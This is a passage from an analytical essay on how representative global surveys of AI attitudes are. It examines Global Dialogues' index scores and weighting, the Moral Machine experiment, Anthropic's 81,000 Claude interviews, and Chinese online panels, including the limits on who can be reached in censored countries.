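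The finest comparison divides the world into 2,699 groups by country, sex and age, so a sample of 1,000 cannot score 1 on it. In the paper's simulations, an ideal sample of that size would score about 0.79. But sample size explains very little of why the country score falls short of 1. An ideal sample could reach 0.95 on the more demanding comparison by country and urban or rural residence, and would score at least that high by country alone.

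The region score is surprisingly low for a survey with regional quotas. If Prolific had filled every quota, the score should be close to 1, unless Prolific's regions differ a lot from the UN's. About 24% of the places were in the wrong region, and 17% were on the wrong continent. The most likely cause is the redistribution of unfilled places. About 40% of the places were in the wrong country, with 24 percentage points coming from imbalances between regions and 16 from imbalances between countries in the same region.

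Comparing the region and country scores gives some evidence about whether people in China took part. If Eastern Asia had its full share of participants but none lived in China, the region score would show no error there, but the country score would lose 0.176, China's share of the world's population. The country score would then be at least 0.176 below the region score. The difference averaged 0.16 and stayed below 0.176 in all seven rounds, so in each of them either some people in China took part or Eastern Asia had too few participants. In the eighth round the difference was 0.19, so Eastern Asia could have filled its quota without anyone living in China.

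We can infer much less from the country score alone. A sample with nobody from China can score at most 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, because other countries can't make up for the missing 18%. The measured score is 0.60, so even the complete absence of China would explain only 18 of the 40 points lost. At least 22 must come from shortfalls in other countries.

Leaving out Russia, Iran and Vietnam as well would lower the highest possible score only to about 0.78. The 22 countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2025 have about a third of the world's population, so a survey with no residents of these countries could still score 0.67, higher than the 0.64 of the best Global Dialogues round. Prolific probably reached people in some of these countries, but a survey could score 0.64 without reaching any of them.

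### What weighting can and cannot repair

In post-stratification, researchers multiply each person's answer by q/p, where q is their group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. In the invented world, each of the 20 people in C gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10, and each of the 480 people in B gets a weight of about 0.6.

The weights correct the balance between the countries, but they make the estimate less precise. If three of the 20 people in C misread a question, the weighted result changes as though thirty people had. The design effect measures this loss:

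design effect = Σ qᵢ² ÷ pᵢ

This sum equals 1 for a proportional sample. In the example it is 0.5²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.48 + 0.2²/0.02, or about 2.69, and Country C accounts for 2 of that. Dividing 1,000 by 2.69 gives an effective sample size of 372, so the weighted survey is about as precise as a proportional one with 372 people.

Having too few people from a group in a sample reduces precision far more than having too many. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* gives the example of a group with 10% of the population but only 1% of the sample, which needs a weight of 10. That group adds 1 to the design effect, instead of the 0.1 it would add with a proportional share. A group with 1% of the population and 10% of the sample adds only 0.001, so its surplus answers waste money but barely affect precision.

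If a country has no respondents, there are no answers to weight, so an analyst has two main options. She can drop the country and rescale the other countries' weights to total 100%, which assumes that its people would have answered like the rest of the world on average. Or she can merge it with its neighbours, which in Eastern Asia would mean using Japanese and South Korean answers to represent more than 1.4 billion Chinese people.

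Hadfield and Konya use the first approach to calculate their design effects, which can make a survey look much more precise after it loses a country. If the researchers in the invented world replace all 20 of their respondents in C, the censored country, with 20 more from B, then A and B have 500 respondents each, and their rescaled population shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. The design effect falls from 2.69 to 1.06, and the effective sample size rises from 372 to 941. The GRI barely changes, falling from 0.82 to 0.80.

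A low design effect is reassuring only if all the important groups are present. Hadfield and Konya recommend publishing the GRI and the effective sample size together, but in this example readers would still miss the loss unless they also knew that C had no respondents.

Global Dialogues has a mean design effect of 3.04 by country, sex and age. Dividing the average sample of 1,075 by 3.04 gives about 354, but Hadfield and Konya report a mean effective sample size of only 189. Their figure is lower because they count only respondents in "matched" groups, which have at least one respondent and a population figure. Judging by the averages, only about 53% of respondents count, since 189 is roughly 53% of 354.

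Almost half the sample drops out here, which is strange because the UN's population table covers 237 countries and territories, so practically every adult should belong to a group with a known population. Mismatched country names are probably not the cause, because the figures by country and urban or rural residence imply that nearly everyone matched. The paper does not explain the loss, which may come from how the software combines the categories rather than from who took part.

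The same problem could affect the headline score of 0.34. Respondents who match no population group cannot raise the GRI, so if only 53% matched, the score could not exceed 0.53 however well Prolific had recruited. Part of the low score may come from a data-processing problem. The country score of 0.60 is a safer guide to who is missing.

With 189 people, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of 1,075. One discrepancy in the published results is larger than either margin. In the organisation's review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives could, while Agnew gives 37% for a nearly identical statement about government representatives. The two figures may come from different rounds or wordings. The 58% may also belong to a different question, since Banks reports it as the share of people who trust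 their chatbots.

Agnew does not mention any weighting. If her percentages come from the raw data, they keep the precision of the full sample, but countries where Prolific recruits easily count for more than their share of the world's population. A reader from an under-represented country would have reason to prefer weighted figures, even though they are noisier.

### A better score than the World Values Survey

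Hadfield and Konya also applied the index to the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of beliefs and values. It uses probability samples, while participants in Global Dialogues have signed up with Prolific and chosen to take part. Their figures and the organisation's scorecard give these averages:

| | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People per round | 1,075 | 57,600 |
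| Countries per round | 59 | 40 |
| GRI by country | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| GRI by country, sex and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| GRI by age | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GRI by urban or rural residence | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Effective sample size by country, sex and age | 189 | 5,695 |

Global Dialogues matches the world's population by country better than the World Values Survey does, because it covers more countries and tries to include more people from large ones. The World Values Survey interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries, which is sensible for comparing nations but represents the world's population poorly. The Collective Intelligence Project says on its results page that "deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling". But a convenience sample is made up of whoever is easy to reach, which describes people recruited through an online platform better than it describes a probability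 sample.

The World Values Survey matches the world's mix of ages and of urban and rural residents more closely than Global Dialogues does. The urban and rural score has only two categories, so it can be used to estimate how many rural people took part in Global Dialogues. About 45% of the world's population was rural in 2018, the date of the benchmark. Global Dialogues scored 0.63, which means its rural share was off by 37 points. Hadfield and Konya confirm that rural people were under-represented, so only about 8% of participants were rural. Weighting the sample by country and urban or rural residence reduces its effective size to about 96.

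The index also favors broad samples, whatever the research question. A perfect random sample of a million people in China would score only 0.18 by country, since 82% of humanity would be missing, but it would be a far better source on Chinese opinion than any round of Global Dialogues. The claim to be the most representative survey has some support if "representative" means matching the world's distribution of people across countries, but the index doesn't show that the survey accurately reports what people in each country think.

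Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high GRI can still give biased results if the respondents within each group are not a random selection. Their main comparisons use country, sex, age, religion and urban or rural residence, but not education, income or internet use.

Surveying only internet users can noticeably change a result. Agnew reports that "more than 1 in 10 people across the planet" use AI for emotional support every day, but the figure comes from an online survey, and about a third of humanity has no internet connection. If exactly 10% of internet users did this and nobody without internet could, the share of all people would be below 7%.

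In a censored country, selection within a group could be even stronger. Suppose Prolific found 11 people in Iran, six men and five women, with a realistic mix of ages. Iran would count as well represented on the index even if all 11 were engineers in Tehran who paid for a VPN and were paid through relatives in Canada.

The effective sample size of 189 leaves out this kind of error because it measures only the precision lost to weighting. Suppose selection within groups shifted a result by a modest 5 points, on a question that splits opinion about evenly. With that bias added to the sampling error, as in the invented survey at the start, a round of Global Dialogues would be about as accurate as a random sample of 65 people.

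## The Moral Machine and Anthropic's 81,000 interviews: volunteers from a website

Prolific recruited participants for Global Dialogues to reflect the world's population. The Moral Machine and Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, both far larger AI preference studies, used open invitations and analysed the answers of whoever accepted. This can bring in people whom a crowdwork platform would turn away, but the makeup of the sample then depends on who hears about the study and finds it interesting.

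### A game about crashing cars

The older study is the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when someone is certain to die. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million visitors.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website see two pictures of what could happen after a car's brakes fail, and click on the outcome they prefer. In one example, a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers will die: a man, a woman and a boy. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows visitors a summary of their choices and compares those choices with other people's. Visitors can play as many times as they like.

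A program assembles the dilemmas at random. Each session has 13, two for each of six contrasts and one that is completely random. The contrasts are humans or pets, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The program also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues put the number of possible dilemmas at about 26 million, excluding the completely random ones.

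Because the scenes were assembled at random, the researchers could separate each factor's effect from the rest of the scene. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means that about 75% spared the young in a straight choice between the two. Visitors also strongly preferred sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

The standard error of the age result was 0.08 points, and Awad and colleagues left the 95% confidence intervals off their chart because they were too narrow to matter. As in the invented survey with a million respondents, that precision means only that the result would vary little with another 2.3 million visitors of the same kind.

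The researchers wanted to inform policy, and they compared their results with rules that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017, which would forbid cars to distinguish between people by age. They warned of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, though they did not argue that governments must follow the majority. They also predicted "strong public agreement" with cars that sacrifice a few people to save many. All their evidence for what the public would accept came from people who had chosen to play the game.

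### Who played

The researchers added an optional demographic survey to the site four months after the launch. It provided details for about 586,000 people, roughly a quarter of the total. They were aged 15 to 75, and only 27% were women.

The shortage of women had little effect on the overall preference for sparing female characters. Awad and colleagues found that men were about 6 points less inclined than women to spare them. If women had made up half of the players instead of 27%, the overall preference would have risen by only about 1.4 points (0.23 × 6). The researchers ran similar comparisons for age, education, income, politics and religion, using data from 492,921 people who had filled in the survey. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences.

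That is good evidence that the main results don't depend on the site's mix of men and women or of graduates and non-graduates. But it compares players only with other players, so it can't show how players differ from people who never visited the site.

The site's geographical reach also looks greater than it was. *Inside the Moral Machine* compares its map of respondents to satellite images of the "world at night". The map has a dot for every location where someone made at least one decision, so a single visitor in a Siberian village gets the same dot as thousands of visitors in London. Similarly, the count of 233 countries and territories includes 103 with fewer than 100 respondents each. The researchers used only the other 130 for comparisons between countries.

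Still, the nurse in Kerman would have found this study much easier to enter than PRISM. If her connection worked and nobody blocked the site, she could have started without registering, proving her identity or arranging a payment. The subject was also fairly safe, since few governments arrest people for their views on what a car should do when its brakes fail. The site had Arabic, Chinese and Russian versions but none in Persian or Vietnamese. The pictures would have helped her, though people who read one of the site's ten languages were probably still more likely to find it and stay.

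Several censored countries passed the threshold of 100 respondents. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia appear in the country analysis, and the rankings in Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* include China and Iran. National results were based on between 101 and 448,125 respondents. The data are public, so anyone can check how many Iranians responded before quoting the result for Iran.

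Even that count has a weakness, because the researchers assigned people to countries by geolocation, which a VPN can mislead.

### What the Eastern cluster can mean

Awad and colleagues used the national results to sort countries into moral clusters. They gave each of the 130 countries nine scores, one for each preference, and rescaled the scores so that all nine preferences had the same spread. An algorithm then merged countries with similar scores into groups, and those groups into larger ones, at each step making the merger that added least to the variation within groups.

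The researchers found three large clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster contained Japan and Taiwan along with mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was weaker there than in the other two clusters.

The method treats every country as one point, whether it had 101 respondents or 448,125. Standard error grows with the square root of the factor by which the sample shrinks, so a small country's can be estimated from the worldwide figure. For 101 people it would be about 0.08 × √(2,300,000 ÷ 101), or 12 points, for a margin of error of about 24 points either way. A country with so few respondents could easily be ranked far from its true place.

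Chance can't explain the whole pattern, however. The clusters broadly match a well-known map of world cultures based on other surveys, and the Scandinavian and English-speaking countries formed their own groups within the Western cluster. Random errors would have scattered these countries instead of grouping them.

Self-selection is harder to rule out, and it could have made the measured differences between countries too small or too large. If the site attracted similar young, well-connected men in Jakarta, Riyadh and Stockholm, the true differences may be larger than the measured ones. But selection also varied between countries, because Japanese visitors could play in their own language while Iranian and Vietnamese visitors needed a foreign one. Part of any difference between Japan and Iran could therefore be a difference between ordinary internet users and people with a foreign education.

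The clusters were soon used to group countries in other work. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) applied the same three labels to its countries. Newspapers went further and wrote about whole nations, as in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail*. It would have been more accurate to write about visitors to an American website whose internet connections appeared to be in China.

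### Everyone with a Claude account

Anthropic asked much broader questions. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, the website of its chatbot Claude, to an interview about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews. Its opening message, which a participant posted online as *what the ai*, said the conversation would take 10 to 15 minutes. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, Claude asked everyone four questions: what they had last used AI for, what they would have it do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and what they feared might go wrong. Claude adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Other copies of Claude then categorized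 the interviews, for example by the main thing each person wanted and every concern they raised.

Anthropic told participants in a notice that it would use their responses to improve its models as well as for research. The interviewer ran on free and paid personal accounts, but not on the version of Claude sold to companies.

The most common wish, at 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. The most common worry was unreliable answers, at 27%. Claude rated 67% of the interviewees as positive about AI overall. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of that figure from 67% of "people" to 67% of "interviewees".

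About 23,000 of the interviewees were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. South Asia, with a quarter of the world's population, supplied about 5,000, or 6%. Reweighting the regions would not change the overall sentiment much, because negative sentiment ranged only from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe, and any weighted average must fall between those two figures. Differences in who had a Claude account within each region could affect the results far more.

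Anthropic also reports that sentiment was positive "everywhere", with no country below 60%. This claim probably does not cover all 159 countries. Suppose 20 of them had only ten interviewees each, and the true share of positive users was 70%. Each sample would have about a 15% chance of falling below 60%, and the chance that all 20 reached 60% would be about 4%. Anthropic probably left out countries with very few answers, and these likely include countries where people struggle to get an account.

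### How a company can keep out people whom the censor lets in

Claude is not officially available in several of the countries that matter most here. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published three months before the interviews, says the company's terms prohibit use in certain regions, including China, for legal, regulatory and security reasons. Lantern, a company that sells a tool for getting around internet blocks, also lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Hong Kong and Macau, but not Vietnam.

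In China, Anthropic's decision not to serve people there seems to be a bigger obstacle than the government's firewall. Voidly (2026), which measures internet blocking, found in April 2026 that every test connection from China to claude.ai got a normal response, while every connection to chatgpt.com failed. In Russia, between about 4% and 8% of test connections to five Western AI services showed signs of interference. Conditions may have been different in December, but if they were similar, the open invitation excluded most people in China because of Anthropic's decision.

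Some people there use Claude anyway. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes start-ups, researchers and technology enthusiasts who have developed increasingly sophisticated workarounds. They could have received the invitation like any other user.

However, they would probably not have been counted as Chinese. According to Lantern, Claude checks a user's internet address every time she uses it, so a user in Shanghai has to appear to be somewhere else. She could be counted under China only if Anthropic used other information, such as what she said about herself in the interview.

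If Anthropic assigned people to regions by internet address, her answers would count toward the region where her VPN server was located. Suppose 300 people in mainland China took part. They would make up 3% of the roughly 10,000 people in East Asia if they all used servers in Tokyo, 10% of the roughly 3,000 in Southeast Asia if they all used servers in Singapore, and about 1% of the 23,000 in North America if they all used American servers.

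### Whose opinion is East Asia's?

Anthropic's finding about East Asia is particularly easy to misread. Governance, meaning weak laws or oversight, came up in 12% of East Asian interviews, compared with 15% worldwide. Surveillance and privacy came up in 7%, compared with 13% worldwide and 17% in Western Europe. Both East Asian figures were the lowest of any region. East Asians more often worried that AI would weaken their thinking (18%) or take meaning out of their lives (13%). Anthropic concluded that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while East Asians worry more about how using it affects them personally.

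With 10,000 interviewees, the margin of error on the 7% is about half a point, so sampling error does not explain the difference from Western Europe. But China has about 86% of Eastern Asia's population, and its residents were not supposed to have accounts. If nobody in mainland China took part, the 7% describes Claude users in the places where the other 14% live. Since Lantern also lists Hong Kong, Macau and North Korea as closed, these users must have been mostly in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

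Those are three democracies. Low concern about surveillance among their residents does not show that people in China accept surveillance, and it is poor evidence for an "Asian" attitude to privacy. Every quotation in the article labelled with an East Asian country comes from Japan or South Korea. The newsletter Savvy Monk restated the finding as one about "Countries like Japan and South Korea", which describes the people who could take part more accurately than Anthropic's wording does.

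The regional average depends almost entirely on the missing answers. Suppose Anthropic had opened Claude to mainland China and interviewed its users there in the same way. Weighted by population, the figure for the region would be:

East Asian share = 0.14 × 7% + 0.86 × mainland share

| Mainland users who raise surveillance | Share for the whole of East Asia |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 7% | 7% |
| 14% | 13%, the same as all interviewees |
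| 19% | 17%, the same as Western Europe |
| 30% | 27% |

If one in five mainland users had raised the subject, East Asia would have shown more concern than Western Europe, even with the same answers from Japan and South Korea.

A few VPN users in the sample would not fix this. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 were in mainland China, that Anthropic knew this, and that 20% of them mentioned surveillance. To produce the published 7%, 6.3% of the other 9,500 would have to have mentioned it. Weighting the two groups by population would raise the regional figure from 7% to about 18%. But the design effect would be nearly 15, so the 10,000 interviews would be about as precise as 675. The result would also depend on 500 people who had got around Anthropic's block and who may not think like their compatriots, as a later section on Beijing students describes.

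Those 500 would also have had reasons to be careful. They were breaking the company's terms while talking to its own interviewer, from accounts they had taken trouble to get. Anthropic told participants that researchers would see their answers without their identities, but that its Trust and Safety team might review interviews flagged for breaking the rules. A user in Shanghai could reasonably decide to avoid talking about the authorities.

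The 7% also counts only people who raised surveillance without being asked about it by name, so it may leave out others who worry about it. Claude asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values, and another copy of Claude recorded the concerns that came up. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average. Someone who talked at length about losing the ability to think for herself may have been just as worried about privacy without mentioning it. Differences in how Claude classifies Japanese, Korean and English answers could account for some of the gap.

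### How users differ from everyone else

Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who found AI valuable enough to keep using, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Both probably made the answers more positive. People may also have put less effort into the later questions, and Anthropic removed those who did not answer the one about concerns. Particle.news' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports that filtering cut the number of responses by 29%, from 112,846 to 80,508. If people gave up more often in some regions than in others, the filtering could have changed the regional comparison.

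The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. People who like Claude may be reluctant to complain to it about AI, although others may tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a person.

Everyone interviewed was a user, and another Anthropic survey gives some idea of how much that matters. For its Public Record, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 through the polling company YouGov and weighted the results to match the census. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% feared job losses, compared with 70% of non-users.

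If 10% of adults in a country with the same two figures used AI daily at work and the rest didn't use it at all, a study of users alone would put the fear of job losses 14.4 points too low (0.90 × 16). The gap could be larger, smaller or reversed in a country where using a foreign chatbot requires a VPN.

Patterns among users also don't reliably extend to non-users. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people in occupations where Claude does more of the tasks were more worried about losing their own jobs. Those in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. But in the American survey, non-users worried more than users, the opposite of what extending this pattern to people who have no contact with AI would suggest.

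This weakens one of Anthropic's explanations for the greater optimism of poorer regions, that losing a job to AI feels abstract where few people use it yet. That may be right, but it can't be tested by interviewing AI users. Anthropic also suggests that early adopters in these regions are unusually keen on new technology. This explanation fits the same interviews, and it would mean that the users' optimism is little evidence of what their neighbours think.

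### What volunteers are good for

An open invitation works well for finding out what kinds of hopes and problems people have. In the interviews, a mute office worker in Ukraine described working with Claude to build a program that speaks for him, and a former butcher in Chile described starting a business after having barely touched a computer before. One such account is enough for a developer to learn that a use exists, and a questionnaire with fixed answers would probably have missed both accounts.

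Large volunteer samples can also show which views users tend to hold together. In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The order of the questions may have encouraged people to pair a hope with a related fear, but Anthropic points out that the strength of the link varied a lot between topics, which the order alone would not explain.

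The Moral Machine needed many players because its dilemmas combined nine factors. A survey of 1,000 people answering 13 dilemmas each would have produced too few decisions to study all the combinations, let alone in 130 countries. The program also chose at random whether a player saw a child or an old man in front of the car, so the comparisons between dilemmas are sound regardless of who played. The experiment therefore gives solid evidence about what influenced these players' choices, but much weaker evidence about how many Saudis or Iranians would agree with them.

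For claims about shares of a population, Anthropic recommends checking the interviews against structured surveys that ask about each subject directly. Anthropic could survey the American public, and it plans to extend the Public Record to other countries. To check the East Asian figure on surveillance, a researcher would have to ask people in mainland China who have never used Claude, through a survey company that can legally reach them.

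## Surveys of AI attitudes in China through domestic online panels

Survey companies with panels in mainland China can reach people whom Anthropic and Prolific could not. Their results have given China a reputation as the country most optimistic about AI. Many readers encounter this claim in the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition, shows that respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products.

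Stanford took its figures on Chinese public opinion from a survey by the polling company Ipsos and a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, rather than conducting its own poll. Claims that Chinese people trust AI are often based on a third survey, by the public relations firm Edelman. All three used online panels, so their Chinese respondents did not need a VPN.

### Three polls and their fine print

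Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2022, 78% of its Chinese respondents agreed, the highest share of any country surveyed. Stanford HAI reports that this share had risen nine points by spring 2025, which implies about 87%. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025. Its global surveys usually include about 1,000 people from mainland China.

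The 2025 figure is hard to check because Ipsos gave Stanford data from China that may not appear in Ipsos's published reports. Ipsos also warns in its standard methods note that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and reflect the views of its more "connected" part. Stanford HAI omits this warning from its discussion of the Ipsos results.

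Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could inflate the 87%. Such people would have said that AI products both excited them and made them nervous. A large majority of the Chinese respondents said the products excited them, but fewer than half said the products made them nervous, so most were not agreeing with everything.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the Melbourne and KPMG study *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, an average of just over 1,000 per country. Dynata, a large panel company, supplied the respondents between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person answered questions about one randomly assigned subject: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Trusting a system meant being willing to rely on its output and share information with it.

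In the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) summary for China, 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 92% accepted or approved of it, and 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The average acceptance score was 3.8 out of 5, so the 92% must include many lukewarm answers. Two thirds were concerned about negative outcomes, and 63% wanted regulation.

Gillespie and colleagues report that 76% of their Chinese sample had a university degree. In the 2020 census, roughly one Chinese adult in five had any higher education, including short college courses. The researchers also report that people over 65 made up 10% of the sample instead of the expected 17%, and that respondents were more urban than the population. Stanford HAI repeats a general warning about this survey, but its example is Nigeria, not China.

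Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in mainland China online in October 2025, along with similar samples in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States. Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% of the Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of the Americans.

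Edelman calls its samples representative by age, gender and region, but says in an appendix that online samples are younger, more urban and more affluent in countries where fewer people use the internet. The same page puts internet use at 92% in China and 93% in the United States. National household surveys have found many more Chinese households that do not actively use the internet than the 92% figure suggests, so the warning may apply to China, although a reader of the appendix would probably assume it does not. Most Chinese internet users have also never joined a survey panel.

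Edelman's survey could be reported as showing either 87% or 54% support for AI in China, depending on the question. When Edelman asked the same people how they felt about the growing use of AI, 54% called themselves enthusiastic or passionate. Another 10% were hesitant or resistant, and most of the rest must have chosen the middle option, "comfortable".

### First among which countries?

In the Melbourne and KPMG data, China scored 5.0 out of 7 for trust, behind Nigeria at 5.3 and India at 5.2. Nigerian respondents were also the most convinced that the benefits outweigh the risks, followed by Chinese respondents. Graduates made up 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian one, so all three countries' rankings reflect very unusual parts of their populations.

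The trend is unclear too. Edelman found that 78% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI in November 2023 and 87% in October 2025, but Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2025) reported an Edelman figure of 72% in between. Gillespie and colleagues found that Chinese respondents' willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.3 to 4.9 out of 7 between late 2022 and the end of 2024. Worry also fell slightly, although it rose in the other 16 countries with data for both years. People may have become less worried about AI in general but more sceptical of its answers. The panels may also have changed, since neither survey followed the same people over time.

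### Who joins a Chinese panel

Panel companies publish figures that show how much work their quotas have to do. GMO Research, a Japanese company, advertises a Chinese panel of 19 million people, fewer than 2% of the country's residents aged 15 and over. People aged 60 and over make up 22.9% of that population in the census but only 2.1% of the panel. Dividing each age group's share of the panel by its share in the census shows how far the panel leans towards the young (a perfect match would be 1):

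| Age group | Panel share ÷ census share |
|---|---|
| 15–19 | 2.3 |
| 20–29 | 2.9 |
| 30–39 | 1.5 |
| 40–49 | 0.6 |
| 50–59 | 0.2 |
| 60 and over | 0.09 |

A person in her twenties is about 30 times as likely to belong to this panel as a person over 60. A random sample of 1,000 members, weighted to the census by age, would have a design effect of about 3.9 and an effective sample size of roughly 250. Age quotas avoid that loss, and the panel's 400,000 or so members over 60 are more than enough to fill a quota of 229. But few Chinese people over 60 answer online questionnaires for rewards, and those who do may differ from others their age in their attitudes to technology.

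Academic researchers often use cheaper services. The best known is Wenjuanxing, also called SoJump, which says it has 3 million registered users. According to the guide *Using SoJump.com*, researchers paid at least 6 yuan per response in 2022, and respondents typically received 20 to 30% of that. For the cheapest surveys, that share comes to 1.2 to 1.8 yuan, or about 17 to 26 US cents.

Wenjuanxing discards some answers before the researcher sees them, including answers from repeated IP addresses. The address check stops one person from answering repeatedly, but it could also remove honest respondents who share a connection, such as workers in a factory dormitory.

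*Evaluating SoJump.com as a tool for online behavioral research in China* compares the results of the same studies run on Wenjuanxing, Credamo (a competitor) and Cint (an international marketplace for survey panels). Wenjuanxing's respondents were younger, better educated, more urban, richer and more often female than Cint's. The paper treats Cint as the national benchmark, but Cint's respondents are online volunteers too, so Wenjuanxing's users probably differ even more from the population as a whole. Credamo's respondents differed from Cint's more than Wenjuanxing's did, in both behaviour and answer quality.

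According to *Using Credamo*, Credamo lets researchers choose respondents by *hukou*, the household registration that links a person to a particular place. A researcher could use this to recruit more people from rural families, but many of them would have moved to a city, because registration does not always change when a person moves.

An older study, *The Faces of China's Online Labor Markets*, contains the most informative comparison with face-to-face surveys. Li, Shi and Zhu recruited 1,419 adults in summer 2016 on Zhubajie, a website where freelancers compete for design work and other tasks, and compared them with respondents in four national surveys from 2008 to 2013. The freelancers were more often male, young, urban, highly educated and members of the Communist Party.

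Li and colleagues then weighted the sample by age and gender. The weighting fixed the gender balance and improved the age balance, but made the sample even less like the national surveys in urban registration and employment. This is probably because a 55-year-old on a freelancing website is less typical of her age group than a 25-year-old is. Giving her answers more weight makes the sample more urban as well as older.

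The freelancers trusted the government less than respondents in the national surveys did, especially local government, and they expressed less national pride. Internet users in the national surveys differed from non-users in the same directions. The journal version, *The face of internet recruitment* (2018), concludes that the weighted sample is useful for studying Chinese internet users, which is a narrower claim than pollsters make when they report what "China" thinks.

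These differences matter for AI because people who trust their government may also trust the technology it promotes. If so, online panels could make Chinese people look less optimistic about AI than they are. Education and income probably have the opposite effect. Gillespie and colleagues found that, across all the countries they surveyed, graduates and people with higher incomes trusted AI more.

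The Chinese respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG study were far from typical of the country's workers. Among those with jobs, 93% said they used AI at work, up from 89% in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. China's official internet statistics agency counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024. Even if all of them had jobs, they would have been only about a third of China's roughly 730 million workers. Gillespie and colleagues asked about a wider range of AI tools, but that can hardly explain the whole difference in a country where more than a fifth of workers are in farming.

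### What a foreign sponsor may ask

Under rules the National Bureau of Statistics issued in October 2004, foreign organisations can run surveys in China only through a Chinese agency licensed for foreign-related surveys. The rules also cover surveys by Chinese institutions if they use foreign money or if the results go to a foreign organisation. Market research needs only the agency's licence, but each "social" survey also needs the authorities' approval, and its questionnaire must show the approval number on the first page.

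A poll about whether shoppers like AI assistants can pass as market research, but a question about whether AI should refuse to help the police identify protesters would be much harder to get approved. Wenjuanxing forbids surveys on politics, religion, ethnicity, human rights and democracy, among other subjects, citing Chinese law. Enforcement is uneven, though. *Using SoJump.com* reports surveys on the platform in 2020 and 2021 that included a standard question about political ideology.

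Sending survey answers out of China is usually easier than getting permission to run the survey. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, restricts exports of personal data, but rules from March 2024 exempt most organisations that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. Exporting sensitive data, such as a person's religion or health, requires a certificate or a contract filed with the authorities, even for a small number of people. The law does not cover fully anonymous answers.

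The authorities punish firms that skip the approval. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, about $1.5 million for conducting foreign-related investigations without permission. Late that year Gallup, one of the few foreign pollsters with its own operation in China, told clients it was leaving the country.

The American pollster Pew Research Center last surveyed mainland China in 2016. Its report *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 27% of people across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI. China was not one of the 25, so how its residents would have answered is unknown.

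Companies that still poll in China leave out some questions. Edelman did not ask people in China whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, though it asked people in the other four countries. It also did not ask Chinese respondents about their political leanings. It did ask them how comfortable they were with AI use by government, business, the media and their own employer, and 66% to 77% were comfortable with each.

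Foreign readers learn a lot from these surveys about whether Chinese people find AI useful, but much less about whether they object to how officials use it. Even when a political question is permitted, the answers can be hard to interpret. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 58% of Chinese respondents were concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections, although China holds no competitive national elections. They may have been thinking of elections abroad.

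### What interviewers found

The World Risk Poll offers a way to test the panels because Gallup, which conducts it, normally phones or visits a random sample of the population. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned the poll. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports that the first round, in 2019, covered 150,000 people in 142 countries. Gallup asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

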